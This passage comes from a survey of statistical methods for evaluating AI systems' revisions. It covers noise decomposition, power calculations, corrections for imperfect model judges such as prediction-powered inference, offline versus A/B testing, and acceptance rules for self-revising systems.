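Wang divides the variance of a gain into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the different outputs that a system produces on the same task. Data noise comes from having sampled these tasks and not others, and it exists because the expected gain differs from task to task. By the law of total variance, the two add up exactly:

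Var(d) = Var over tasks of the expected gain + average over tasks of the variance within a task.

Repeating a run reduces only prediction noise. This is the only noise that affects benchmark accuracy, as defined earlier, but generalized accuracy is affected by both kinds.

Prediction noise can be large for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of a single run was typically 1.5 points. A reported improvement of two or three points from one run could therefore be luck. Two runs of one agent began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory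 and fixed the issue.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. In principle zero removes the randomness, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause differences, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did not consistently reduce the variation between runs. It can also change the ability the researcher wants to measure. One agent solved 31.4% of the issues at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

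Miller gives another reason to leave the temperature alone. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total is still 1/4, but it is all data variance, which asking the same questions again cannot reduce. Wang observed a similar shift on a set of coding problems, where the total noise was about the same at both temperatures tested but was mostly data noise at 0.2 and mostly prediction noise at 0.8.

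### Estimating the two parts

To separate the two parts, a researcher needs at least two draft-and-revision pairs per task. With K pairs per task, the estimates are

prediction variance = the average over tasks of the variance among a task's K gains,

data variance = the variance of the task averages − prediction variance / K.

(The variance among K gains uses K − 1 as its divisor.) An average of K gains still contains some prediction noise. If this noise is not subtracted, two identical systems would seem to differ in ability from one task to the next. Wang tested the estimate with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Without the subtraction, the typical error was about 70% of the true value even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the same bias affects every question and does not average out.

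Some researchers instead run the whole test several times and take the variance of the overall scores. This method measures only prediction noise, and does so imprecisely. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 questions, its estimate had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

Wang's method needs one change for revisions, because it compares models that answer independently, where any answer from one can be paired with any answer from the other. A revision depends on its draft, so the researcher has to keep the two together and calculate their difference first, as the formulas above do. Researchers can instead fit one statistical model to all the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) does this with generalized linear mixed models, which also estimate each question's difficulty.

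Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only a published accuracy, p. The variance of the difference between two models on one question is about p(1 − p), roughly half the variance of an unpaired comparison. The rule fits many test sets and more than 100,000 pairs of models. It holds if two similar models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and u is usually close to 0 or 1. If their answers are independent, exactly one is correct with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) under the distribution Wang uses for u.

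The rule is less suitable for revision. At 60% accuracy it gives a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.078 in case A and 0.138 in case B. A revision often keeps the draft's answer, so its result is more strongly correlated with the draft's than another model's result would be. A researcher who has the counts of repairs and breaks should use those instead.

### What averaging gains, and what it hides

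Wang's full figures for HumanEval, again for two typical models at about 50% accuracy, show how much averaging adds to pairing.

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

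Averaging helps most after pairing, because pairing removes much of the data noise and leaves mainly prediction noise. Wang found this on most of the test sets.

A second example compares two training runs that start from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference had a z-score of 1.7, which is not significant in a two-sided test at 5%. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), z rose to 3.5. If all the noise were independent between checkpoints and the measured difference stayed the same, z would have risen by a factor of √5, to 3.8, so the result is close to what we would expect if nearly all the noise were prediction noise.

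But averaging over checkpoints changes the claim. The higher z-score is evidence that one stretch of training produced better models than the other, not that any particular checkpoint was better. With only one training run per method, it is also not evidence about the methods in general.

Wang also warns that the average may be the wrong measure. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%. If each model's wrong answers don't coincide too often, a majority vote over enough attempts brings both close to 100%. A revision step that only makes a model's answers more consistent could likewise show a real gain over single drafts but none over a majority vote among drafts.

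Averages can even favour the less useful system. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A only 10%, but if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers from repeated attempts, A will eventually solve every problem while B will never solve more than half. With enough repeats, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant, so the researcher must decide separately how large a gain is worth having.

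All of Wang's data come from tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for groups of related questions. Open-ended work may behave differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.6% to 33.7% of the variance in single outputs to differences between repeated outputs from the same model and prompt. That share would probably be larger in a paired comparison, since pairing removes some of the other variation.

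### Drafts, revisions and verdicts

A revision experiment has more levels than a comparison of two models. The system writes drafts of each task, revises each draft, and a referee gives one or more verdicts on each revision. Suppose there are n tasks, D drafts per task, R revisions per draft and J verdicts per revision, and each verdict compares a revision with its draft. The variance of the average gain is

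Var = (1/n) × [σ²(task) + σ²(draft)/D + σ²(revision)/(DR) + σ²(verdict)/(DRJ)].

Here σ²(task) is the data variance. The next two terms are the variances between drafts for the same task and between revisions of the same draft, and the last is the variance between verdicts on the same revision. If the referee instead scores each draft once and compares that score with the scores of several revisions, an error in the draft's score affects every comparison, so it belongs in the draft term.

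Every term is divided by n, but the other numbers reduce only some of the terms. That is why tasks are the independent units. Ten revisions of one draft share a task and a starting point, so if the task is unusually easy to improve, all ten will benefit. Successive rounds are even less independent, because each round starts from the text that the last one produced. A researcher should therefore calculate one average gain per task and compute the standard error from only those n averages.

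Suppose the 200 tasks have a between-task variance of 0.01 and a within-task variance of 0.13. With one draft and revision per task, the standard error is √((0.01 + 0.13)/200), or 2.6 points. With five drafts per task, each revised once, it is √((0.01 + 0.13/5)/200), or 1.3 points. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give 1.2 points, which is only slightly too small. With 50 pairs per task, the same mistake is serious, giving 0.4 points when the correct figure is 0.8.

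Where to add repeats depends on which steps the noise comes from. If the within-task variance of 0.13 consists of 0.06 from drafts, 0.05 from revisions and 0.02 from verdicts, the possible designs compare as follows.

| Design | Standard error (points) | Gain detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one draft, revision and verdict each | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 200 tasks, five verdicts on each revision | 2.5 | 7.0 |
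| 200 tasks, five revisions of each draft | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 200 tasks, five drafts, each revised once | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 tasks, one draft, revision and verdict each | 1.2 | 3.3 |

For the same number of outputs, new tasks reduce noise most, if the researcher can get them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divides the variance of judged scores in a similar way and also finds that adding distinct test scenarios always reduces the total variance. Repeated verdicts are usually inexpensive, but they barely reduce noise here and would not reduce it at all with a checker.

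Model judges can give different verdicts on identical inputs, even with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times under these conditions, and the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, these flips mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the limited sample of prompts added more uncertainty to the ranking than the flips did. For two noisier judges, the list of the top three or five models differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

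A judge's scores for single answers may be noisier than its choices between two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in the single-answer scores came from differences between repeated scorings of the same question. More verdicts from the same judge will reduce that noise but not a consistent bias. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that adding tasks only makes a biased estimate more precise.

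### The smallest gain an experiment can detect

Power is the probability that a test will find a gain of a given size if it exists. For a two-sided test at 5%, the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that line 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest gain detectable with 80% power is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

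This gives about 7.4 points for the design with one draft and revision per task and 3.8 points for the design with five. If the researcher chose a one-sided test in advance, the multiplier is about 2.5 and the figures fall to 6.6 and 3.3 points. More repeats on these 200 tasks cannot reduce the two-sided figure below 2.0 points, because the between-task variance of 0.01 would remain.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of tasks an experiment needs, which is 2.8² × Var(d)/δ², where Var(d) is the variance of the average gain on one task and δ is the gain to be detected. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 2,750 tasks with one draft and one revision each, or about 710 tasks with five of each. Researchers have to estimate the variances from earlier data or a small pilot.

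Miller applies the same reasoning to a test of 198 questions and calculates that taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance between questions, but its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. With the same correction, detecting a 3-point difference when there is no prediction noise requires about 730 questions instead of Miller's 969.

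Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for prediction noise on the same 500 issues. A claim about software issues in general also has to account for data noise, which more runs would not reduce.

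### Four ways to misread the results

Researchers often give each version its own interval and wrongly conclude that there is no difference if the intervals overlap. In the running example, the interval for accuracy is 53.2% to 66.8% for the drafts and 57.3% to 70.7% for the revisions. These overlap heavily, but the same two intervals would result if the system had made eight repairs and no breaks, which has a one-sided p of 0.004. Separate intervals ignore the pairing. Requiring that they not overlap is too strict a test even for unpaired results, since two intervals of equal width that only just touch correspond to a two-sided p of about 0.006. Reporting one interval for the average difference per task avoids both problems. For eight repairs and no breaks, that interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points.

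Normal approximations can fail on small task sets. Suppose revision makes four repairs and no breaks on 20 tasks. The usual formula gives an interval of about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero, but the exact two-sided p is 0.125. With the same four repairs on 200 tasks, the interval still excludes zero, but only barely, and the exact p is unchanged because the added tasks are all ties.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated data to test confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, were also too narrow. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero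 width, while the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior distribution of possible accuracies and updates it with the results. Their main simulations favored this method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution it assumed. But its intervals were generally at least as reliable as those based on the normal approximation in further simulations that used other distributions. For right-or-wrong results on a small set, an exact or mid-p test is a simple safeguard.

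With graded scores on very few tasks, the researcher should replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks, and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. If 0.054 is the average over the five tasks, that task accounts for the whole lead. The author ran each configuration three more times and correctly averaged the repeats into one score per task. This gave five paired observations, for which the multiplier is 2.78.

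Reporting the best of several rounds produces an apparent gain from noise alone. Suppose revision has no effect in any of four rounds. Each round's measured gain has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the gains have a correlation of 0.5 because they all use the same drafts. The best round will then show a gain of 1.9 points on average and pass a one-sided 5% test about 14% of the time. Reporting only the best run is misleading for the same reason. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80 on an expenses task, but Qwen scored only 0.10 on another run. The researcher should choose the round before seeing the results, or choose it using one set of tasks and report the gain on a new set. A system that makes such choices repeatedly needs stricter acceptance rules.

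Finally, a non-significant result from a weak test does not prove that revision does nothing. The 200-task experiment would miss a true gain of 4 points about two-thirds of the time with one draft and revision per task, and about 15% of the time with five. A null result should therefore be reported with an interval and the smallest gain the experiment could reliably have detected. To claim that revision brings no worthwhile gain, the researcher should first say what gain would be worthwhile and then show that the whole interval lies below it. A measured gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.3 has an interval of −2.1 to 3.1 points, which rules out a gain of 4 points but not one of 2.

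## Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes, since 2025

Scoring more tasks does not remove a model judge's consistent errors. Suppose revision has no effect, but the judge overrates revisions by enough to add 3 points to the measured gain. With a variance of 0.14 per task, as in the earlier design with one draft and one revision, a one-sided 5% test would show a significant improvement about 30% of the time with 200 tasks. With 2,000 tasks, the false positive rate would rise to 97%, because the estimate gets closer to 3 points when the true gain is zero.

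*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows the same limit in real comparisons. For 23 pairs of systems on which human voters had a clear preference, it measures how many verdicts each of five model judges needed to reproduce that preference reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while 50 or more human votes were needed on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual people. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively at every sample size tried, because they favored the system voters liked less or were split too evenly.

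Researchers can instead estimate the judge's errors from a sample of outputs that people have also labelled, and then correct for them.

### From the judged rate to the true rate

A judge that passes or fails each output can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The outputs it passes are a mixture of right answers and wrong answers it failed to catch, so

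judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Here the "true" rate is the rate at which people would pass the outputs.

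Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 60% of 2,000 drafts. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 57.1%. The ordinary standard error of the judged rate is 1.1 points, but this ignores the fact that sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty. If people labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the judge scored n other outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

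[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the judged rate, θ the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error in the example is 3.8 points. Judging an unlimited number of drafts would reduce it only to 3.5, since the rest comes from the human-labelled sample.

Lee and colleagues tested a version of this interval with small-sample adjustments. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judged rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini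 as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the win rate based on human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model being judged.

### When revision changes the error rates

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on drafts and revisions, then

judged gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gain.

An imperfect judge of this kind understates the gain but gets its direction right, provided it does better than chance. Suppose revision raises the judged rate from 60% to 68%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 both before and after revision, the true gain is 8/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 11.4 percentage points.

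But revision may also make wrong answers more convincing, as seems to have happened in the earlier experiments where judges' scores drifted away from human ratings. The last column below shows the effect if specificity falls to 0.6 on the revisions.

| | Drafts | Revisions, same error rates | Revisions, specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 51.4% | 61.7% | 50.4% |
| Wrong answers passed | 8.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
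| Judged rate | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| True rate | 57.1% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| True gain (points) | | +11.4 | −1.1 |

The same judged scores could come from a large improvement or a small loss. The true gain is zero if the judge's specificity on revisions is about 0.61. More verdicts from this judge would not distinguish the two cases. Human labels on drafts would not either, because they would correctly give a specificity of 0.8 for drafts but would not measure it for revisions. The labelled sample must therefore include both drafts and revisions.

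Much smaller changes in the judge's error rates matter when the true gain is small. Schultzberg gives an example in which the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on the old version's outputs and 0.87 on the new version's, with a specificity of 0.95 on both. A true improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. If a researcher has no labels for the new version but can justify a limit of 3 points on any change in the error rates, the measured loss implies a true effect between −3.8 and +3.2 points, so the researcher can't tell whether the new version is better or worse.

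Estimating the error rates separately for each version makes the result less precise. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers labelled for drafts, and the same again for revisions, the estimated loss of 1.1 points in the last column has a standard error of about 7 points. If the researcher instead assumed equal error rates and used only the labels on drafts, the standard error of the 11.4-point gain from uncertainty about those rates alone would be 0.8 points. Most of that apparent precision comes from assuming that the error rates are equal, which the researcher cannot test using only labels on drafts.

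*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate a new model that no human has rated. It uses past comparisons by humans and the judge to model how the judge's preferences depend on features such as length and formatting, then uses that model to adjust the judge's verdicts on the new model. This could help when revisions mislead the judge in the same ways as older outputs, but it would be less reliable for new kinds of error.

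### Prediction-powered inference for paired differences

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. For revision, a researcher can apply it directly to the change on each task:

estimated gain = judge's average gain on all judged pairs + average of (human gain − judge's gain) on the labelled pairs.

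The second term estimates the negative of the judge's bias. People score both the draft and the revision in each labelled pair, so the correction accounts for any change in the judge's error rates between drafts and revisions.

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 pairs and finds 360 repairs and 200 breaks, a gain of 8 percentage points. People and the judge both score another 200 pairs drawn at random from the same source, with these results.

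| | Human: repair | Human: no change | Human: break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: repair | 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Judge: no change | 4 | 134 | 6 | 144 |
| Judge: break | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 160 | 18 | 200 |

On the labelled pairs, the judge finds a gain of 8 points (16 out of 200) and people find a gain of 2 (4 out of 200). The average discrepancy is −6 points, so the corrected gain is 8 − 6 = 2 points.

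The variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's gain divided by 2,000, plus the variance of the discrepancy divided by 200. Here that is 0.274/2,000 + 0.176/200, so the standard error is 3.2 points. This is no better than using the 200 human-labelled pairs alone, because the judge disagrees with people on 36 of those pairs and subtracting its scores adds about as much noise as it removes.

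A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimated gain = human average on the labelled pairs + w × (judge's average on the other pairs − judge's average on the labelled pairs).

If the judge finds a larger gain on the labelled pairs than on the rest, the labelled pairs were probably easier to improve than usual, so the estimate moves down. The weight given to the judge depends on how closely its changes track the human ones. At zero, the judge has no effect, and at one, the method is the same as the original. The best weight in this example is about 0.49.

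| Method | Gain (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 8.0 | 1.2 | 5.7 to 10.3 |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 2.0 | 3.2 | −4.2 to 8.2 |
| Original prediction-powered method | 2.0 | 3.2 | −4.3 to 8.3 |
| With the best weight | 2.0 | 2.5 | −2.9 to 6.9 |

After correcting for the judge's errors, the result is compatible with a moderate gain, no gain or a small loss, even though the judge's verdicts alone look like strong evidence of improvement.

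Exact tests can't be applied directly to corrected scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts nine standard tests to prediction-powered inference. For right-or-wrong scores it uses a corrected paired t-test, because McNemar's test has no such correction. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, the corrected tests' false positive rates stayed close to 5%, even when the judge had several biases at once. These simulations assumed the labelled items were a random sample.

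### How the corrections compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) compared the main corrections on simulated data and on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, gave the methods only a judge's verdicts for the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. The table shows the results for nominal 90% intervals, with widths on a scale from 0 to 1.

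| Method | Share of intervals containing the human win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Anywhere from 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Original prediction-powered method | Slightly over 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The simple correction's intervals contained the true value every time because they covered most of the possible range. They were so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which also multiplies the sampling error. For the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46. At 1.14, the correction divides by 0.14 and makes that error about seven times larger. At exactly 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information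 about the true rate. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the simple correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

For right-or-wrong scores, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance achievable in large samples without further assumptions. Its results on the Arena votes were still unimpressive. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would alone have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

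Lee and colleagues show one advantage of the simple correction over prediction-powered inference. It still works when the labelled outputs are right more or less often than the outputs under test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. In the earlier example, the judge overstates the success rate of drafts by 2.9 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the same amount from the revisions' judged rate and gives 65.1%, but the true rate with unchanged error rates is 68.6%. Neither method is reliable if specificity falls to 0.6. Using only the labels on drafts, prediction-powered inference would then give a gain of 8 points and the simple correction a gain of 11.4, when the true change is a loss of 1.1.

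### Which outputs people should label

The safest design is to have people label both the draft and the revision for a random sample of tasks. If people label only the pairs on which the judge was unsure, or the first few to finish, the judge's errors on those pairs may not be typical. Ordinary prediction-powered inference does not account for human comparisons chosen in response to earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method that does.

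The sample of human labels also has to be large enough to estimate the judge's errors. Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, partly because earlier work found that prediction-powered methods can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Fifteen is a minimum for the method to behave properly and is usually too few to detect a realistic gain. Developers should not measure the judge's errors with labels they used to improve its prompt, since this would make the judge look better than it is.

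For the simple correction, the balance of right and wrong answers matters too. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labelled answers of each kind and then choose the numbers that minimise the width of the interval. When the judge's error rates are low, the best ratio of wrong to right answers is approximately

(1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)].

If the judge passes 90% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, this gives about one wrong answer for every six right ones. The judge's errors on right answers matter more in this case because nearly all the answers are right. Error rates may also differ between kinds of task, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that lets them vary across parts of the test set.

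A high rate of agreement between a judge and people doesn't justify running tests on the judge's raw scores, but many researchers do this and use labelled samples only to report the agreement rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth at rate r can overstate or understate a success rate by as much as 1 − r. With 90% agreement on both drafts and revisions, the measured gain could therefore be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

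Arawjo found that the risk of false positives can increase with agreement. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when standard agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge makes little random error, even a small, consistent bias becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong scores, false positives became less common as agreement rose but did not disappear.

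All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the people who label the outputs also overrate polished answers, the corrected estimate will include their bias.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The value of a judge depends on the correlation, ρ, between its scores and the human scores. With unlimited judged outputs, the best correction can make n human labels as precise as up to n/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. For a revision experiment, ρ is the correlation across tasks between the change in the judge's score and the change in the human score. In the example with 200 labelled pairs, ρ² is about 0.40, and PPI++ gives the same precision as 316 pairs labelled by people alone.

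Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half for right-or-wrong scores. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it scores. This is likely when a system judges its own revisions, or when developers evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge.

Under this limit, a judge can save at most half the labels, and it may save none. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The judge's pass rate equals the system's accuracy, and its verdicts are correct on 90.5% of answers. But the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so the judge saves no labels.

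In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a simple verdict helped slightly. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the saving was always below two. Dorner and colleagues used models from 2024, so the measured savings may be out of date, but the mathematical limit applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

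The limit can be exceeded when those conditions don't hold. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Grouping similar outputs and choosing a sample to label from each group can also help, although in the researchers' tests this rarely reduced the number by more than a factor of two.

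The simple correction saves fewer human labels than it could. The formula in Lee and colleagues implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required accuracy, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. Arawjo's rule of thumb for prediction-powered methods is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

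### Offline gains and gains with users

Even a perfectly corrected gain measures only what the human labels measure. A developer may care more about whether a change helps users. Companies usually measure that with an A/B test, which gives the old version to some randomly chosen users and the new version to others. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, examines when a gain measured offline, on test tasks, is good enough evidence to skip the A/B test.

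The decision concerns changes to a system, so the developer needs to know whether past changes with larger offline gains also produced larger gains with users. Agreement between a judge and human raters on individual outputs doesn't show this. In Schultzberg's main example, a customer-support system, the offline score is the share of replies that resolve the customer's problem according to a judge. The outcome with users is the share of problems that stay resolved for a week without help from a human agent.

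Noise in both the offline and A/B measurements can hide a real relationship. In the example, true offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true gains with users. Only 80% of the variation in measured offline gains and 50% of the variation in A/B results is real, so the measured figure would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. Schultzberg recovers the true relationship by subtracting the known sampling variances, and uses it to set a rule that limits the risk of a wrong decision to 10%. The developer installs a change if its offline gain is above 2.9 points, rejects it if the gain is below −3.0, and otherwise runs an A/B test. Even with this fairly strong relationship, about 80% of changes would need an A/B test.

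The relationship was much weaker in real data from Upworthy, a news website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. Schultzberg had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with clicks for 183 headline changes. After correction for noise, the judge's ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an A/B test. Clear headlines are not necessarily the ones people click on, and measuring clarity more precisely would not change that. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that measure something closer to the desired outcome.

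The relationship between offline gains and gains with users, learned from one kind of change, may not hold for another. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, offline gains explained 72% of the variation in gains with users for one kind of change, 2% for the other and 27% for the two combined. When a developer applied the combined rule to the second kind, 10.6% of the changes it approved did not help users, about twice the intended 5%.

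When developers follow such a rule and install changes with high offline gains without an A/B test, they also no longer learn how those changes affect users, so the relationship between offline gains and effects on users could weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg therefore recommends running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would have approved without one.

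## Acceptance tests for systems that revise themselves repeatedly, since 2025

A self-revising system may test hundreds of candidates, comparing each with its current version. A 5% risk of accepting a useless candidate is tolerable for one decision, but over a hundred such decisions at least one false acceptance is almost certain, and every later proposal then builds on the mistake. Since 2025, researchers have designed acceptance rules that limit errors over a long sequence of decisions, but these rules require more testing and reject more real improvements.

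### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most self-revising systems use greedy acceptance, which keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on a validation set by any amount. Suppose a candidate that is no better than the incumbent changes the outcome on eight tasks, and each change is equally likely to fix a failure or break a success. The candidate wins if at least five of the changes are fixes, which happens in 93 of the 256 equally likely patterns, or 36% of the time. If the system tests five such candidates on separate sets of tasks, it has a 90% chance of accepting at least one. An accepted candidate appears to have gained three tasks on average, which is 7.5 percentage points on a set of 40.

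A larger validation set makes harmful candidates less likely to win, but not useless ones. If only 40% of discordant pairs are repairs, the candidate wins 17% of the time with eight pairs and about 2% with 100. A useless candidate wins 46% of the time with 100 pairs, more often than with eight, because exact ties are rarer.

Some systems add a second set of tasks as a safeguard. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model edited the scaffold around itself after studying its failures on one set of tasks. A second set, whose records the model never saw, served as a regression test. The system accepted an edit if the number of passes rose on at least one set and fell on neither. This rule is only slightly stricter than greedy acceptance. A useless edit that changes eight outcomes on each set passes it 33% of the time, compared with 40% for greedy acceptance on all 16 changed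 outcomes together. When several edits pass in the same round, the published algorithm merges them and adopts the merged version without first comparing it with the incumbent.

The final scaffolds scored higher on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores on the same two sets determined which edits were kept, and the rule excluded any edit that lowered either score. The largest gains are still far too big for selection to explain. On AppWorld, a test of work across several applications, GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on the 90 tasks whose records it was never given. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model passed one more of 66 attempts on the second set.

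### What a reused validation set measures

Two 2015 papers, *The Reusable Holdout* by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, explain why a validation set becomes less trustworthy as a developer keeps using it. Each score reveals a little about the particular tasks in the set, and later candidates can exploit that information.

Blum and Hardt show how this can happen without anyone seeing the answers. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 40 questions. Someone fills in 100 answer sheets at random, learns each sheet's score, and keeps the 44 or so that scored above half. These sheets average about 57% correct, so a majority vote among them gets about 83% of the 40 questions right, but it would still get only 50% of new questions right.

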